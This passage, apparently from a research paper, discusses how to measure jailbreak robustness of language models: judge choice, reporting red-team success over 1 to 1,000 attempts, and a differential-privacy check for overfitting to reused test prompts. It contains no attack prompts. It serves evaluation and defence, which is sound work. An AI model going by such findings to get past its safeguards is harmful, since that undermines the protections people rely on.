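All four tests need the same scorer. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), replacing one AI judge with another raised Llama-3.1-8B's measured rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0.11% to 1.12%. Changing the judge between the first row and the second could easily look like overfitting. People should also check a sample of the verdicts and remove faulty prompts from the new source before counting failures.

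A single failure rate in the last row means little unless readers know how much effort the red-teamers made. The developer should report the rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per request, along with the hours and tools the red-teamers used. If each search begins with the unaltered prompt, the rate after one attempt should match the third row, which provides a check on the procedure.

The developer could test what stability contributes by repeating the exercise but showing its engineers only noisy, differentially private scores on the reused set while they build the defence. The theory predicts a smaller difference between the first two rows, but gives no reason to expect the increases from 1.5% to 12% or from 12% to 90% to shrink.
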